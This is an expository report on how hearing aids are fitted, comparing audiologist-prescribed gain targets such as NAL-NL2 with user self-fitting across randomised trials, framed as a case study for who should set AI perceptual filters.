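# Prescribed targets versus user choice when AI filters what people perceive

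## How hearing aids are set, and what an AI perceptual filter is

A hearing aid picks up sound with a microphone, amplifies it and plays the result into the wearer's ear. In a clinic, an audiologist (a professional who tests hearing and fits hearing aids) measures what the person can hear and enters the results into a published formula, which gives a target for how much the aid should amplify each pitch. The wearer can also set the aid by ear. Since October 2022, adults in the United States have been able to buy a hearing aid over the counter and set it this way without seeing a professional. The two methods often give the same person different settings, and researchers have run trials to find out which serves the wearer better. Other systems that filter what people hear or see, such as social media feeds, raise the same question of whose judgement to follow, but most have not been tested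 in trials as direct as these.

### From the hearing test to gain

The hearing test produces a graph called an audiogram. The audiologist plays pure tones through headphones and marks the quietest level at which the person hears each one. Pitch, or frequency, runs from left to right, from about 250 to 8,000 hertz (Hz). UCSF's *How to Read Your Audiogram* gives a bass drum as an example of a sound at the low end and a bird chirping as one at the high end. Level increases downward in decibels (dB), so a lower mark means worse hearing. Zero is the average threshold of people with normal hearing. A person with a 50 dB loss at 4,000 Hz therefore hears a tone at that pitch only when it is at least 50 dB above that average.

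UCSF classes hearing thresholds of 26 to 40 dB as mild loss and 41 to 55 dB as moderate. In the most common pattern of loss, typical of ageing, hearing stays fairly good at low pitches but drops at high ones. People with this pattern can still hear vowels, which are mostly low, but miss high consonants such as s, f and th. They often complain that they can hear someone talking but cannot make out the words.

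Decibels are logarithmic. According to Merck Manuals' *Measurement of Loudness*, an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound intensity and roughly twice the perceived loudness. It puts a whisper at 30 dB and normal conversation at 60 dB, so conversation has a thousand times the intensity of a whisper and seems about eight times as loud. *Evaluating and optimizing hearing-aid self-fitting methods using population coverage* (Vyas, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) took 3.75 dB as the smallest difference between two hearing-aid settings that a wearer can perceive. By that measure, a wearer would not notice a difference of 2 or 3 dB between settings.

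Gain is how much the aid amplifies a sound, in decibels. The aid splits incoming sound into frequency bands and applies a separate gain to each, so someone with high-frequency hearing loss, which is common, might get almost no gain at 500 Hz and a good deal at 4,000 Hz.

Gain also has to vary with the level of the incoming sound, because people with hearing loss miss soft sounds but often hear loud ones well enough without help. If an aid added a fixed 30 dB, a soft voice at 50 dB would come out at a useful 80 dB, but a shout at 80 dB would come out at 110 dB, louder than a chainsaw. Nearly every modern aid therefore uses compression, which gives soft sounds more gain than loud ones. University of Illinois' *Dynamic Range Compression and Noise* gives the example of a 3:1 ratio, at which the output rises by 1 dB for every 3 dB increase in input. With that ratio and the same 30 dB of gain for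 the soft voice, the shout gets only 10 dB of gain and comes out at 90 dB.

Compression causes problems in noisy places. The aid usually applies one gain to everything in a frequency band, so when a door slams, the aid also briefly turns down the voice of the person talking. Compression also makes steady background noise louder in the gaps between words.

### The prescribed target and the values inside it

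The idea of calculating gain from an audiogram dates from the 1940s. Almufarrij, Dillon and Munro (2021), in *Is the outcome of fitting hearing aids to adults affected by whether…*, trace it to a procedure that added one decibel of gain for every decibel of loss. The half-gain rule, which adds one decibel of gain for every two of loss, followed soon afterwards. This simplified rule ignores the level of the incoming sound, and clinics have long since moved to better formulas, but it makes the arithmetic of a target easy to follow. For a person with a 50 dB loss at 4,000 Hz, the rule gives a target of 25 dB at that pitch. If the same person adjusts the aid until it sounds right and settles at 15 dB, they are 10 dB under target, and speech at that pitch reaches the eardrum with a tenth of the intensity it would have at the target setting. Much of the research on self-adjustment is about whether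 such a gap harms the wearer.

Most of the targets in these trials come from NAL-NL2, a formula that Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories released in 2011. Two of its developers, Keidser and Dillon (2012), explained in *Siemens Expert Series* how they derived it. They began with an audiogram, a sample of speech at a given level, and an arbitrary set of gains. A model then predicted how much of the amplified speech a person with that audiogram would understand, and a computer program changed the gain in each frequency band to raise the prediction.

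On its own, this procedure would have turned everything up, so a second model estimated how loud the amplified speech would seem to that person and how loud the original speech would seem to someone with normal hearing. Whenever the first estimate was higher, the program lowered the gain in all bands together. The two adjustments ran side by side until they converged on a solution. The developers repeated this for many audiograms and speech levels, then trained a small neural network on the solutions. Clinic software uses that network to produce a target for any new patient.

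Dillon compared the limit on loudness to a child's pocket money in a sweet shop. More gain at one pitch leaves less for others, so NAL-NL2 puts gain where it adds most to the understanding of speech. A badly damaged ear gets little information from a sound even when the sound is audible (about half the normal amount at a loss of 66 dB, by the developers' estimate). For people with severe loss at high pitches, NAL-NL2 therefore prescribes less gain there than other formulas do and favours the middle and low pitches.

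A target of this kind is partly a measurement and partly a value judgement. It puts understanding speech first, within comfortable loudness. Keidser and Dillon acknowledged that wearers also want to tell where sounds come from, notice what is going on around them, and hear natural, pleasant tones. The developers set these goals aside because they did not know how to quantify them and suspected that intelligibility and loudness mattered more. That is a reasonable basis for a default, but someone who would accept missing a few words for a more restful afternoon can reject the target without being wrong about their own hearing.

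Experts who rank the goals differently set different targets. The main rival formula, DSL (Desired Sensation Level), aims to make a wide range of pitches audible at comfortable loudness. Baker and Jenstad (2017) compared a 2005 version of DSL with the predecessor of NAL-NL2 and noted that the two targets can agree to within 1 dB or differ by 15 dB or more, depending on the hearing loss and the level of the sound. These differences may matter less than they appear to. Keidser and Dillon described a study that randomly assigned about 500 children to one formula or the other and had so far found no difference in their language up to the age of five. Still, because two respectable formulas can differ by 15 dB, a wearer who chooses a setting 10 dB away from one of them does not by that choice alone show poor judgement.

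The formula also takes account of what users like. Clinicians had reported that many clients would not accept the gain prescribed by the earlier version, NAL-NL1. The developers found that 187 adults preferred, on average, 3 dB less than NAL-NL1 prescribed, so NAL-NL2 prescribes 3 dB less. It also gives men 2 dB more than women, and new users with moderate loss less than experienced ones, based on what people in those groups chose. These adjustments reflect average preferences, and individuals vary widely around the target. Vyas and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, allowed for preferred settings up to 15 dB above or below the NAL-NL2 target.

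A successor, NAL-NL3, is now in clinical use. The manufacturer GN announced in *World's First with NAL-NL3* (2026) that fitting software with the new formula would be available worldwide from 11 March 2026, and a clinic in Australia carried out the first fitting. According to National Acoustic Laboratories' *NAL-NL3*, its developers applied machine learning to millions of past fittings and collected more than 10,000 responses from wearers in real listening situations. An optional module lowers gain in noisy places for comfort. Pang, Kitterick and Edwards, who work at the laboratory, present the system as a move beyond the "best average fit" and report that the module improves comfort without making speech harder to follow, though this is the developers' own account of their product. The new formula gives comfort more weight than the old one did, but the trials published so far mostly compare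 users' choices with the old one.

### Getting the target into the ear

A hearing aid set to its target on a screen may still deliver the wrong sound at the eardrum, because ear canals differ in size and shape and earpieces leak. Audiologists check for this with real-ear measurement. They place a thin microphone in the ear canal next to the aid, play speech-like sound, and compare the gain there with the target. Clinicians generally accept a match within 5 dB. *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues, 2025) used that criterion and a looser one of 10 dB. The self-fitted aids in the study mostly met the looser criterion and missed the stricter one, usually because users had chosen less gain than NAL-NL2 prescribes at high pitches.

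Many professionally fitted aids also miss the prescribed target. When an audiologist connects a new aid to the manufacturer's software, the software applies an initial fit. American guidelines recommend real-ear measurement, which checks the sound the aid delivers in the patient's ear, yet roughly 70 to 80 per cent of audiologists do not use it routinely, according to *Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise* (2020). Taylor (2009), in *Listener Preferences and Trainable Hearing Aids*, cited earlier findings that the initial fit could fall 10 to 15 dB short of the NAL target at high pitches. The trials usually compare self-fitting with best-practice fitting, a higher standard than many patients get, in which an audiologist does the hearing test, sets the aid to a prescribed target, confirms it with real-ear measurement, and provides counselling and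 follow-up.

### Three ways for users to fit their own aids

Cost was the main reason for letting people get hearing aids without an audiologist. Itatani and Zavaglia (2026), in *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*, cite an average price of about $2,500 for hearing aids with professional services, which roughly 77 per cent of Americans with hearing loss cannot afford. Congress passed a law in 2017 to create an over-the-counter (OTC) category, the Food and Drug Administration issued the final rule in August 2022, and sales began that October. Any adult who believes they have mild to moderate hearing loss can buy an OTC aid without an examination or hearing test, and the rule caps how loud the aid can go.

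The simplest way to self-fit is to choose a preset, a ready-made pattern of gains. In the trial *Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes*, participants at a tablet kiosk listened to recordings made through four presets and chose the one they liked. Designers often start from NAL-NL2 when they create presets, so people who choose by ear are often choosing among options based on that formula. Vyas and colleagues describe a set of four presets that came within 10 dB of the NAL-NL2 target for 70 per cent of the audiograms in a national database of adults with mild to moderate loss.

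Users have more freedom when they can adjust the controls themselves. The Ear Machine system has one wheel for loudness and another for the balance between low and high pitches. In another system, Goldilocks, the user adjusts loudness, "crispness" (more high pitches) and "fullness" (more or less of the low ones) in turn until they are satisfied with the sound. But making these adjustments takes effort. Six of the 26 people who tested Goldilocks needed help with it, and in one consumer survey up to half of potential buyers of over-the-counter aids said they would not be comfortable tuning their own.

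The third way is a hearing test through the device. A phone app plays tones through the aids or earphones, the user taps the screen after hearing each one, and the software calculates the gains. Such tests can be fairly accurate. Itatani and Zavaglia report an evaluation of Apple's version with 25 adults, in which 86.5 per cent of thresholds fell within 10 dB of those from a standard test.

This last method is self-fitting only in the sense that no professional is present. The user supplies hearing thresholds, and a formula still determines the target from them, at least until the user starts to adjust the result. With wheels or presets, the user judges the sound by ear. Studies often put all three methods under the same label, so when a self-fitted aid does as well as one fitted by an audiologist, the meaning of the result depends on which method the participants used. If the app calculated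 a target, the result shows that software can substitute for the clinician, but it is weak evidence that users' preferences can substitute for the formula.

### What counts as a good result

Most trials rely first on questionnaires about everyday hearing. The Profile of Hearing Aid Benefit (PHAB) has 66 statements about situations such as following a conversation in a crowded shop. People mark how often each statement is true without the aid and with it, and the difference is the self-reported benefit. The abbreviated version, the APHAB, has 24 items covering quiet settings, background noise, echoing rooms and the unpleasantness of loud sounds. With the Glasgow Hearing Aid Benefit Profile (GHABP), people rate a few standard situations, such as a conversation in a busy street, and can add others that matter to them. They also rate directly how much the aid helps. Satisfaction scales overlap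 with these questionnaires but also cover things like appearance, cost and whether the aid was worth the trouble. Two common satisfaction scales are the Satisfaction with Amplification in Daily Life scale (SADL) and the seven-question International Outcome Inventory for Hearing Aids (IOI-HA).

Speech-in-noise tests measure performance rather than opinion. In the Quick Speech-in-Noise test (QuickSIN), the listener repeats sentences while a babble of other voices gets louder relative to the speaker. The score shows how much louder speech must be, relative to the noise, for this listener than for someone with normal hearing. The Connected Speech Test (CST) uses short passages on everyday topics, also against babble, and the tester counts the key words the listener repeats correctly.

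Two further measures come from daily life. Many aids log how many hours they are switched on, which provides a check on wearers' own recollections, since people often overestimate how much they wear their aids. Researchers can also send prompts to wearers' smartphones several times a day to ask how well they can hear at that moment, so wearers don't have to summarise weeks of listening from memory.

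Whether the prescribed target or the user's own setting looks better can depend on what is measured. Speech tests measure something very close to what NAL-NL2 was designed to maximise, so they should favour the prescribed target. Satisfaction ratings also reflect comfort and sound quality, where a person's own setting might do better. Hours of use are ambiguous, because a gentle setting that does little for speech may be easy to wear all day. Speech scores can fall while satisfaction rises, and then the better setting depends on which of the two one values more. A finding of no difference also needs careful interpretation. *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids* (Albazee, Alismail and colleagues, 2026) pooled the randomised trials and found no significant difference in self-reported benefit, but rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

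### From hearing aids to perceptual filters

A hearing aid is one kind of perceptual filter, a system that selects, suppresses or alters what reaches a person's senses. An AI perceptual filter does this with a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. A model trained on recordings of voices and noise can pick out speech in a restaurant and remove most of the background noise. In a social media feed, a model predicts which posts a person is likely to click on or linger over, and the platform puts those at the top, so the person may never see posts that rank low. The restaurant diner can briefly switch the filter off to hear what it was removing, which is much harder to do with a feed.

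Every such filter raises the question of whose judgement should set it. In a clinic, it could be the wearer's or that of an audiologist using a formula. With a feed, it could also be that of the company that runs it, which earns money from users' attention and has no equivalent of a prescribed target.

The other question is what protects users from their momentary preferences, meaning what they pick or respond to on the spot. These may well match their considered preferences, which are what they endorse on reflection, with experience of the alternatives. The wearer who settled at 15 dB might have done so in the first ten minutes because 25 dB made cutlery sound harsh, and might come to like the higher setting after a month. Or they might try both for a month and still want 15 dB, in which case it is hard to see what a clinician would be protecting them from. A device that learned only from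 where the wearer left the control on the first day could not distinguish these two cases.

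## Randomised trials of professional fitting against self-fitting

People who buy hearing aids over the counter tend to be younger than clinic patients and to report milder difficulties, so comparing the two populations would not show which way of fitting works better. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning volunteers at random to an audiologist or a self-fitting procedure. The volunteers wear the aids at home for some weeks, and researchers then compare the groups' ratings and test scores. Six such trials supply most of the evidence. In each, both groups wore the same devices, so any difference beyond chance came from the settings, the service that went with them, or both.

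### A trial with a placebo group

*The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes* (Humes, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports the first placebo-controlled trial of hearing aids. The researchers recruited older adults in Indiana with mild to moderate hearing loss who had never worn an aid, and 154 completed the six-week trial. For 53 people, audiologists set the aids to NAL-NL2 targets, confirmed the match with real-ear measurement, and spent 45 to 60 minutes teaching each person to use and look after them. Another 50 had the same appointments but received placebo aids, which the audiologists set to add no gain.

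The remaining 51 chose without help from aids labelled X, Y and Z, which the researchers had programmed with NAL-NL2 targets for three of the most common patterns of hearing loss in older Americans. Before choosing, they watched a short video, tried on ear tips and tubes, and listened to speech, music and everyday sounds from a tablet.

On the main questionnaire, the PHAB, the audiologists' clients improved by 17 percentage points with the aids, the self-selectors by 12 and the placebo group by 4. Both amplified groups clearly improved more than the placebo group, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. On the Connected Speech Test, the average benefit was 21.3 for the audiologists' clients, 26.6 for the self-selectors and 8.7 for the placebo group, in units that correspond roughly to percentage points. The difference between the two amplified groups could again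 have been due to chance.

The groups differed more in how much they liked the aids. After six weeks, 81 per cent of the audiologists' clients said they were likely to keep them, compared with 55 per cent of the self-selectors and 36 per cent of the placebo group. The audiologists' clients were also significantly more satisfied with the aids' features. The researchers charged some participants $3,600 and others $600, and the ratings did not depend on price, although 17 of the 20 people who eventually returned their aids had paid the higher price.

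Hours of use and willingness to buy are imperfect measures of benefit, because they evidently depend a good deal on expectation and attention as well as on hearing. More than a third of the placebo group wanted to keep their aids, which did nothing, and the group wore them for 6.0 hours a day, compared with 7.1 hours for the audiologists' clients and 6.1 for the self-selectors.

### Why the self-selectors were less satisfied

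The self-selectors understood speech as well as the audiologists' clients but wanted their aids less, and the design of the speech test may partly explain this mismatch. Speech came from in front of the listener and babble from behind, and both amplified groups had directional microphones, which favour sound from the front. The researchers also gave directional microphones to some of the placebo group. Those 18 people improved by 19.1 units on the test without amplification, while the 32 placebo participants with ordinary microphones improved by 2.8. The subgroups are small, and the first started from lower scores, so the contrast may be exaggerated, but it suggests that the microphones produced much of the improvement on this test. Because both amplified groups had them, their equal scores are weak evidence that the difference in gain was harmless.

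Thirty of the 51 self-selectors chose aid X for their left ear, and for 24 of those 30, another aid on the table with more gain at high pitches would have suited their audiogram better by the NAL-NL2 standard. Humes and colleagues suggest that underpowered aids may account for some of the poorer results. For speech at a normal conversational level, though, the shortfall was small. The audiologists' settings scored about 69 out of 100 on a standard index of how much speech information is audible, measured in a test box, and the self-selected ones scored about 65, which was not a significant difference. The shortfall may have mattered more for soft or distant speech, which the speech test did not include.

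The self-selectors also went without the teaching session. On a practical test of inserting, cleaning and looking after the aids, they scored 84 per cent, against 90 per cent for the audiologists' clients. Teaching alone did not make people like the aids more. The placebo group had the full session but rated the aids' features at 3.42, about the same as the self-selectors at 3.48, while people who had both the teaching and the prescribed gain rated them at 3.80. Perhaps new users need some instruction to benefit fully from good amplification. The trial cannot show how much of the gap in satisfaction the lack of instruction explains, because the self-selectors also lacked individually matched gain.

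A second stage of the trial leaves the same doubt. After the six weeks, the researchers told everyone which group they had been in and offered the self-selectors and the placebo group four to five more weeks, this time with aids fitted by an audiologist. Nearly all accepted. The self-selectors' questionnaire scores for benefit and satisfaction rose to about the level of the original audiologist group, but their speech scores and hours of use did not change significantly. The placebo group improved on the speech test as well as the questionnaires. Ten of the self-selectors who entered this stage had planned to return their aids, and six of them changed their minds. In the end, 84 to 89 per cent of each original group kept their aids.

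This is weaker evidence for the audiologist than it looks, because the self-selectors now knew they were getting professional care, had several more weeks of practice, and received new gain and new instruction together. Nobody switched from an audiologist's fitting to a self-selected one, a comparison that would have helped separate the effect of the fitting from the effect of experience.

### Self-fitting through an app

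De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, tested a different kind of self-fitting in South Africa. They analysed results from 64 adults, about three-quarters of them new to hearing aids, who all wore the Lexie Lumen. Half used a phone app that tested their hearing through the aids and then calculated the gain by the manufacturer's own formula. Audiologists fitted the other half to within 5 dB of the NAL-NL2 target. According to MedTech Dive, hearX, Lexie's parent company, funded the trial.

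Nobody could have their hearing aids adjusted for the first two weeks. By then, the self-fitters reported more benefit on the APHAB questionnaire, averaging 28.1 points against 17.8 for the audiologist group, and they also reported wearing their aids for longer. Then 21 of the 32 people in the audiologist group asked for fine-tuning, while only two of the 32 self-fitters asked the company's remote service for help. By six weeks, no difference between the groups was statistically significant.

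By six weeks, the audiologist group had caught up on the IOI-HA, where the totals were 30.2 and 30.7, but the self-fitters' average benefit on the APHAB was still higher, at 30.1 points against 21.4. With 32 people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance, and nearly 4 of the 9 points arise because the self-fitters rated their unaided hearing as worse at the outset. Speech tests showed no meaningful difference between the groups, though more of the audiologists' clients made a clear individual improvement on the QuickSIN (20 of 32, against 14). The trial was too small to establish that the two methods are equal, but it gives no sign that the app's users got less everyday benefit.

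But they had not chosen their initial settings by ear. The app's formula gave less gain at high pitches than NAL-NL2 did, which De Sousa and colleagues think may be one reason for the early lead. The first two weeks were therefore mostly a comparison of two formulas. The rush of requests for fine-tuning suggests that many people found the NAL-NL2 setting hard to tolerate at first. In an ordinary clinic, the audiologist would probably have turned it down sooner.

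An extension of the trial collected questionnaires after eight months. It covered 44 of the original 64 participants, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Itatani and Zavaglia report that self-fitting was still non-inferior, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a limit the researchers had set in advance. The other 20 participants did not respond, and people who have stopped wearing their aids may be less likely to do so. The losses were similar in the two groups (nine self-fitters and eleven people fitted by audiologists), so they probably did not favour either method by much.

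Two other small trials had broadly similar results. In *Validation of a Self Fitting Over the Counter Hearing Aid*, Baltzell, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2025) had 21 people wear the same device for two weeks with their own fitting and two weeks with a clinician's. This crossover design reduces the effect of differences between people by comparing each person with themselves. The self-fitted results were significantly better, but the team cautioned that the clinicians had departed from best practice, which may have made the clinician-fitted results worse. Zheng and colleagues assigned 64 people to self-fitting or professional fitting of an over-the-counter device and found no clear advantage for professional fitting in users' ratings after a month. In their review of the trials, Albazee and colleagues judged this one to have a high risk of bias.

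### The two largest trials

Humes, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *P-CHAT OTC Trial*, returned to the question with 584 people aged 50 to 79 at four sites in Illinois and Texas. None had tried hearing aids before, and all were willing to pay $650 for a pair. Audiologists fitted 190 of them using best practice. The others used a tablet to compare four preprogrammed settings and choose the one that sounded best. The tablet menu had two versions. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Patient Centered Hearing Aid Trial*, the settings differed in loudness on the first and in bass and treble on the second. Northwestern University, which ran the trial, adds that the second menu boosted high pitches more.

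The three groups benefited almost equally. At six months the average benefit on the PHAB was 15.5 points for the audiologist group, 16.3 for the first menu group and 15.3 for the second. The results were similar at six weeks and on a questionnaire about the social and emotional effects of hearing loss. Humes and colleagues concluded that both kinds of self-fitting were non-inferior. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that either self-fitted group could have done up to about 3 points worse than the audiologist group, but probably no more. In the 2017 trial, prescribed amplification gave 13 points more benefit on the PHAB than the placebo, so a 3-point shortfall would be a modest part of a hearing aid's benefit.

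The trial's main weakness is dropout. By six months it had lost 13 per cent of the audiologist group, 23 per cent of those who used the first menu and 25 per cent of those who used the second. If the people who left were mostly those who were disappointed with their aids, the averages make self-fitting look better than it was. Under the deliberately harsh assumption that everyone who dropped out had got no benefit at all, the averages would be about 13.5 for the audiologist group and 12.5 and 11.5 for the two self-fitted groups. The audiologist group would then be ahead, but only by a point or two.

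The participants were also volunteers who had responded to advertisements or heard of the trial by word of mouth (Dhar and Humes, 2026, *Comparison of Direct to Consumer Delivery Models for Hearing Devices*). They knew how their aids had been fitted, but the staff who assessed them did not.

The clearest result in favour of audiologists comes from *Hearing Aid Service Models, Technology, and Patient Outcomes*, a trial by Wu and colleagues at two American universities. The 245 people who completed it were all new to hearing aids. Audiologists gave 83 of them a full fitting, with real-ear measurement, an average of 93 minutes of fitting and counselling, and a follow-up visit after a week. Another 82 chose among four presets at a kiosk without the audiologists' help. An audiologist tested the hearing of the other 80, picked one of the same four presets for each, and gave brief instruction, all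 in a session of at most half an hour.

The main measure was a version of the GHABP that participants answered through repeated phone prompts over a week. On its 5-point scale, the group with the full fitting averaged 4.16 and the kiosk group 3.85. The difference of 0.32 (after rounding) is just above 0.3, which the researchers had set as the smallest difference that matters. They based this threshold on an earlier study in which 29 of 39 people preferred the hearing aid that scored 0.31 higher. The confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.51, so the true difference could be too small to matter to most people, or considerably larger.

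People with the full fitting were also more satisfied and more likely to say they used their aids all the time. The researchers' estimates imply that the probability of saying so was 89 per cent with the full fitting and 77 per cent in the kiosk group. Average benefits on the speech test were practically the same, at 7.6 points for the full fitting and 7.0 for the kiosk group.

The 80 people whose preset an audiologist had picked averaged 3.83 on the main measure, no better than those who had picked their own. The audiologist had used an audiogram while the other group chose by ear, and the audiologist's clients had also received some extra help. Of these trials, this comparison comes closest to testing who should choose, because both groups had the same four options. In comments to HearingTracker's *Audiologist Care Outperforms OTC in Hearing Aid Outcomes, New Study Finds*, the researchers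 said that the short session had improved people's skill in handling the aids but not the outcomes they measured. The advantage of the full service must have come from something that neither preset group had, such as gain shaped to the individual and checked in the ear, longer counselling, or more thorough follow-up.

| Trial | People | How self-fitters set the aid | Self-reported benefit: audiologist vs self-fitted | Other results |
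|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humes and colleagues (2017) | 154 completed | Chose among three programmed aids | 17 vs 12 at six weeks (placebo 4); not significant | Speech similar; satisfaction and wish to keep the aids higher with audiologist |
| De Sousa and colleagues | 64 analysed | Hearing test and formula in an app | 17.8 vs 28.1 at two weeks; 21.4 vs 30.1 at six, not significant | Speech similar; 21 vs 2 requests for adjustment |
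| Humes and colleagues (2025) | 584 enrolled, 465 completed | Chose among four settings, from one of two menus | 15.5 vs 16.3 and 15.3 at six months | More dropout among self-fitters |
| Wu and colleagues | 245 completed | Chose among four presets | 4.16 vs 3.85 on a 5-point scale; significant | Speech similar; satisfaction and constant use higher with audiologist |
| Baltzell and colleagues | 21 completed | Guided by an app | Self-fitted better at two weeks | Clinicians departed from best practice |
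| Zheng and colleagues | 64 analysed | Self-fitting mode of an over-the-counter aid | No clear difference at one month | High risk of bias |

### The pooled result

In September 2026, Albazee and colleagues combined these six trials and described a seventh, with 1,092 people in all. To average results from different questionnaires, they expressed each trial's result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The average difference in self-reported benefit between self-fitting and professional fitting was only 0.01 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from 0.44 in favour of professional fitting to 0.46 in favour of self-fitting. Judging by the spread of scores in the 2017 trial, that is about 5 points on the PHAB in either direction, so either method could still have a worthwhile advantage.

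An average of zero can also hide disagreement between trials, and the reviewers estimated that 89 per cent of the variation in these trials' results reflected real differences rather than chance. The trials by Baltzell and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, which favoured opposite methods, had the results furthest from the rest. Partly because of this inconsistency, the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They warned against reading "no significant difference" as proof that the methods are equivalent.

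They also repeated each calculation with one trial left out at a time. The result for self-reported benefit stayed non-significant whichever trial they removed, but some of the other results changed. Without the South African trial, both satisfaction and hours of use significantly favoured professional fitting. It is uncomfortable that the overall results for these two outcomes depend on that trial, which had only 64 participants and received money from the manufacturer.

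The result for hearing handicap, meaning the social and emotional effects of hearing loss, became significant when the reviewers removed the 2025 trial by Humes and colleagues. Albazee and colleagues say this result favours self-fitting, but they appear to have misread the sign. In both remaining trials, handicap fell further among the audiologists' clients (by 18.2 points against 12.3 in the 2017 trial, and by 20.5 against 13.9 in the trial by Wu and colleagues). With that corrected, all three results that shift do so in favour of professional fitting. The pooled evidence for equal benefit is therefore more stable than the evidence for equal satisfaction, use or relief from handicap.

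### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement between the two largest trials depends on the questionnaire. Both measured the everyday speech problems that the PHAB covers, and neither found a significant difference. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, the PHAB benefit was 16.9 points with the full fitting and 14.1 at the kiosk. The audiologists' advantage appeared on the GHABP and on the satisfaction scale. These two results overlap because the GHABP score includes a question about satisfaction.

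Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that asking people during daily life detects differences that memory blurs. Their own data give this only limited support, because the ordinary GHABP, which relies on memory, also favoured the audiologists by 0.27 points, nearly as much as the phone version. The choice of questions seems to have mattered more than when people answered them. That fits the 2017 trial, where the groups differed in satisfaction but not on the measures of benefit.

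The method of self-fitting may also matter. An app with a hearing test can tailor the gain to the individual, which a preset cannot. In trials of app-based fitting, self-fitting did as well as professional fitting or better, while audiologists had some advantage in two of the three large preset trials. Experience might also play a part. The app trials included people who had worn aids before and would have known what to expect, while the three preset trials took only newcomers. But neither can be the whole explanation, because in the third preset trial, held in 2025 with 584 people, those who chose from presets reported as much benefit as the audiologists' clients.

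The hardest problem is that these trials compared whole packages of care. An audiologist's clients got the prescribed target along with the rest of best-practice fitting, while self-fitters generally got none of it. When the audiologist's group was happier, the target may have contributed little. Wu and colleagues argue that personal rapport was not the cause, citing an earlier study in which a long, attentive fitting did no better than a brief one with the same settings. The difference could still have come from the gain, the instruction or the follow-up visits.

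Some self-fitters also had professional help that a customer in a shop would not get. In the 2017 trial, everyone had a full hearing examination and counselling about the results before the groups were formed. The South African self-fitters could call a support centre after two weeks. Equal results in such trials may therefore be better evidence about self-fitting with help available than about buying an aid and fitting it alone.

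### Choosing from an expert's menu

All of these self-fitters chose within limits. In the three preset trials, they picked from three or four options that specialists had prepared. In the South African trial, a formula produced the starting point. An earlier trial by Sabin and colleagues came closer to free choice by letting people adjust loudness and tone themselves.

A menu of this kind limits how badly anyone can choose. Even the least suitable choice in the Indiana trial was set to a NAL-NL2 target, though one meant for a different hearing loss. No option left out the high pitches altogether or made every sound uncomfortably loud. These trials are good evidence that people can choose within a range experts consider reasonable and lose little or no measurable benefit. They cannot show what would happen if the range were much wider.

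The audiologists also let people depart from the target. In the 2017 trial, both the audiologists' clients and the self-selectors could move the overall level up or down, in steps of 4 dB for mild hearing loss and 8 dB for more severe loss. Across the trial, participants left their aids on the starting setting 74 per cent of the time on average. Two-thirds of the audiologist group in South Africa asked for changes after two weeks, and in the trial by Wu and colleagues, the audiologists who gave full fittings adjusted the gain in response to people's feedback. These trials compared a prescription that users could modify with a choice that experts had narrowed in advance, so the "professional" and "self-fitted" conditions were more alike than their names suggest.

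## Trials that change only the settings or who controls them

Several smaller trials come closer to separating the effect of the gain from that of the service around it, because they gave everyone the same service and changed only the gain or only who controlled it. In most, each participant tried both settings without knowing which was which, so gratitude to a clinician could not raise the score of the clinician's setting.

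### Two fits in one hearing aid

Almufarrij, Dillon and colleagues, in *Listening preferences of new adult hearing aid users*, report a trial in which audiologists at a Manchester hospital stored two fits in the same hearing aid. One programme held the manufacturer's initial fit. For the other, the audiologist had used real-ear measurement to bring the gain closer to the NAL-NL2 target. Neither the wearers nor their audiologists knew which programme was which. The participants had mild to moderate hearing loss and had never worn aids. For six weeks they switched between the programmes wherever they were listening. Each day they noted in a diary how the two compared for clarity and comfort, and which they preferred overall. Of the 58 who started, 45 finished.

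Sixty per cent of participants preferred the initial fit and 22 per cent the real-ear fit, although the initial fit was further from the target (a typical error of 5.3 dB, against 3.2 dB). Participants rated the two about equally clear but found the initial fit more comfortable in both noisy and quiet places. Asked why they had chosen the initial fit, people mostly called it mellow and less annoying. Those who had chosen the real-ear fit said it was clearer and let them hear more treble.

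The trial had no speech test, so it cannot show whether the majority understood speech less well because they chose comfort. Almufarrij and colleagues conclude that the initial fit is good enough for new users of this model, and that clinics could use the time for other kinds of support. The suggestion is bold, since *Outcomes of real-ear measurement-based fitting in unilateral hearing aid users* still describes real-ear measurement as the gold standard. Clinics would save about seven minutes of an hour-long appointment in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Does Probe-Tube Verification of Real-Ear Hearing Aid Amplification Characteristics Improve Outcomes* (Almufarrij, Dillon and Munro, 2021).

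That review, by some of the same researchers, had suggested the opposite. It pooled the preferences of 119 people in three earlier trials. The share who preferred the real-ear fit was 52 percentage points larger than the share who preferred the initial fit.

*Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise*, from Washington University in St. Louis, had the most one-sided result of the three trials. Twenty-four new users wore the manufacturer's default fit for four weeks and a fit matched to NAL-NL2 for another four, in random order. Neither they nor the investigator who tested them knew which fit they were wearing, and nobody could have the settings adjusted. Nineteen of the 24 preferred the matched fit and three preferred the default. The other two later came to prefer the matched fit.

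The matched fit also helped people understand speech in quiet, mainly when it was soft. For single words at 50 dB, the median score was 79 per cent with the matched fit and 64 per cent with the default. At 65 dB, a little above normal conversation, the scores were 92 and 90 per cent, still a significant difference. At 80 dB the two fits were practically equal. For sentences in restaurant noise, the difference was not significant. On the APHAB questionnaire, the matched fit had a small advantage of about 4 points for background noise and none on the other scales.

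Almufarrij and colleagues describe the other two trials in their review. Abrams and colleagues (2012) had 22 American veterans, all experienced hearing-aid users, wear each fit for four to six weeks. Fifteen preferred the real-ear fit and seven preferred the initial fit, a difference that could be due to chance. Boymans and Dreschler (2012) had 73 people in the Netherlands wear each of two fits for six weeks. One was an audiologist's real-ear fit, and the other was the manufacturer's initial fit, which the team adjusted in response to the wearer's comments. About two-thirds preferred the audiologist's fit.

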